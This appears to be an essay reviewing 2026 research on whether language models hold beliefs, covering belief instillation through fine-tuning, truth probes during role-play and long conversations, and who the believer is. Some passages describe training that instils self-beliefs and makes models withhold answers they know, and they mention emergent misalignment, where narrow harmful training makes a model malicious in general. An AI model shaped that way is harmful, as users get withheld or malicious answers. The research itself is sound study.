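If a model has a belief, that belief should also affect what the model does in situations it wasn't trained on. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with beliefs about oneself. It used the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief, such as "I am incapable", influences how a person reacts, what she notices, how she explains events and whether she tries.

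Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. It wrote 343 reactions for each of six core beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposites of these. The reactions rarely named the belief. The researchers then trained six versions of each of ten models, one on each belief's reactions, and gave every version a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average probability per token as the model's choice.

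The questionnaire included kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, such as what the person remembers or why something happened. On these, the models chose the reply that matched their trained belief 31–41% of the time, compared with an average of 17% before training. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect. Among the chosen replies that were as negative or positive as the trained belief, about half expressed that belief, compared with the third expected if the models had only become gloomier or more cheerful. The exception was training on the belief in being unlovable, which increased choices of "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones.

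On factual questions, which were not in the training data, the "incapable" and "capable" versions answered about the same number correctly when they had to answer. But when they could also choose "I don't know", the "incapable" versions chose it about three to six times as often as the "capable" ones, even on questions that both had answered correctly. The "incapable" versions could still answer, but their training made them less likely to do so.

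A dispositionalist could say that these models partly fit the stereotype for believing that one is incapable, though only loosely, since most of their choices on the questionnaire still expressed other beliefs. When Wu and colleagues subtracted one model's general tendency to favour each reply whatever the situation, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of what the model learned may therefore have been to favour certain self-descriptions in every situation. This could still resemble a core belief, since people who think they are worthless tend to think so whatever happens. But Wu and colleagues did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence, and they use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that behaves as Beck's theory predicts.

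### What a model believes when it plays Darwin

An actor who plays Charles Darwin can say that light travels through an invisible ether without believing it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, investigated whether the same is true of language models. They had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of various eras. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have believed, such as the one about the ether, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

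The researchers trained a truth probe on a model's activations for 800 true and 800 false statements, and used it to measure what the model treated as true. They set the scale so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones scored 1. If a model playing Darwin came to treat the ether as real, the score for the statement that the ether exists should move towards 1. They also adapted two of Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. In one, they told the model that many experts disagreed with a claim it had just made, and in the other they asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim.

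Prompting a model to play a character changed what it said but had little effect on what the probe measured. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried three kinds of training, with these results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Movement on the probe's scale | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Fuller training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
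| Harmful medical advice, with no historical character | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers behaved much like an actor. It nearly always identified itself as the character, but it usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged, often without dropping the role.

It is harder to say what the model with the fuller training believed. It defended the character's claims as if it meant them, and it denied far more often than the original model did modern facts that the character couldn't have known. Yet on the probe's scale, the training moved the false claims only about an eighth of the way from false to true. A dispositionalist has good reason to say that this model had partly come to believe those claims, but a representationalist who trusts the probe has much less.

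The last row is for comparison. Researchers had already found that training a model on a narrow kind of harmful text can make it behave maliciously in general, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The figure of 0.28 comes from the two kinds of statement that moved the most, denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of people who committed them, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Statements on neutral subjects hardly moved.

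Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds, or how likely it is to appear in a text, rather than to belief. But its scores were somewhat related to behaviour. The model trained on 300 answers defended about 7% of claims with fairly low scores and 27% of those with fairly high ones.

### Answers that change during a conversation

A long conversation can change what a probe finds, even though the model's weights stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell factual answers from false ones in Google's Gemma 3. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe had perhaps learned to detect the answer the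 model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

They therefore trained a better probe on examples with and without the opposite-day instruction, so that it could not rely on which answer the model was supposed to give. Then they replayed conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The new probe still rated true answers above false ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. On questions about the topic of the conversation, its ratings reversed. A science fiction story clearly labelled as fiction had a much weaker effect.

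Models' stated views can also change a great deal. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's stated views on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. People also change their minds after long discussions and persuasive reading, so these shifts don't show that the models had no beliefs.

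Lampinen and colleagues also gave the model a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, one claiming that they are and the other denying it. After a few turns, the probe's ratings swung back and forth as the speakers alternated. These swings are hard to describe as changes of mind, since a playwright who writes both sides of an argument doesn't change her own mind with every line. The probe seems to have measured what the current speaker would treat as true, which may be quite different from anything the model itself believes.

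This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that playing a character has little effect on a truth probe. The results may differ because Lampinen and colleagues asked about claims that a speaker had just been making, whereas a prompt to play Darwin need not mention the ether. Whether or not that explains the difference, researchers who check a probe at the start of a conversation can't assume that it still measures the same thing later on.

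### Who the believer is

If one model can voice both sides of an argument, it isn't clear who has the beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that this question arises even for people who think ascribing beliefs to a model is only a useful fiction, because they still have to decide which answers belong to the same believer.

A language model gives such different answers in different conversations that no single set of beliefs seems to fit them all, and its weights don't change during a conversation. This makes it hard to treat the model itself, meaning the network with its particular weights, as the believer, though it is the obvious candidate. The computer that runs the model is a worse candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single computer may handle many people's conversations at once.

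Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the idea that the believer is a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computers are. Chalmers prefers a slightly different candidate, which he calls a thread, because a company can switch models halfway through a conversation and he thinks the same believer can continue after the switch.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, and that this is too little for a lasting believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connections are much richer. As a model processes each token, its attention layers store lists of numbers that later steps can use. By their count, when Llama 3 70B predicts what follows the first 100 tokens of a text, it uses 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens.

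These links are real, but they may not be enough to answer Birch. The software could delete all the stored numbers, recalculate them from the transcript with the same weights, and continue the conversation as before, because the transcript and the weights fully determine them. Giving a person a transcript of a conversation, however, can't restore her memories of it.

The experiments provide some evidence for more than one candidate. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them, which is a reason to ascribe the degree of belief to the particular conversation. But the researchers could still predict a model's answers fairly well from its answers after a different piece of reasoning,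 so the answers also had a good deal in common across conversations. Similarly, the beliefs that Wu and colleagues instilled remained, in a weaker form, when they told the model that it was a helpful assistant, so those beliefs did not belong to one conversation or role.

Beckmann and Butlin also defend two views on which the believer is a persona, the character a model adopts. On one view, each conversation has its own persona, and on the other, the same persona can appear in many conversations with a model. They don't claim that either view is clearly correct and accept that there may be no single right answer.

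The best answer may depend on the belief. If a model rejects the ether whichever character it plays, it makes sense to ascribe that rejection to the model. If it is only playing Darwin, it is true of the character that he believes in the ether, just as it is true of Hamlet that he believes he has seen a ghost. A judgement about a particular patient belongs more naturally to the conversation in which the model reached it. So if a chatbot says in one conversation that a patient is probably healthy and in another that she is probably ill, the two conversations may simply contain different judgements, without the chatbot having changed its mind. In that case, the patient has no reason to trust the later one more.
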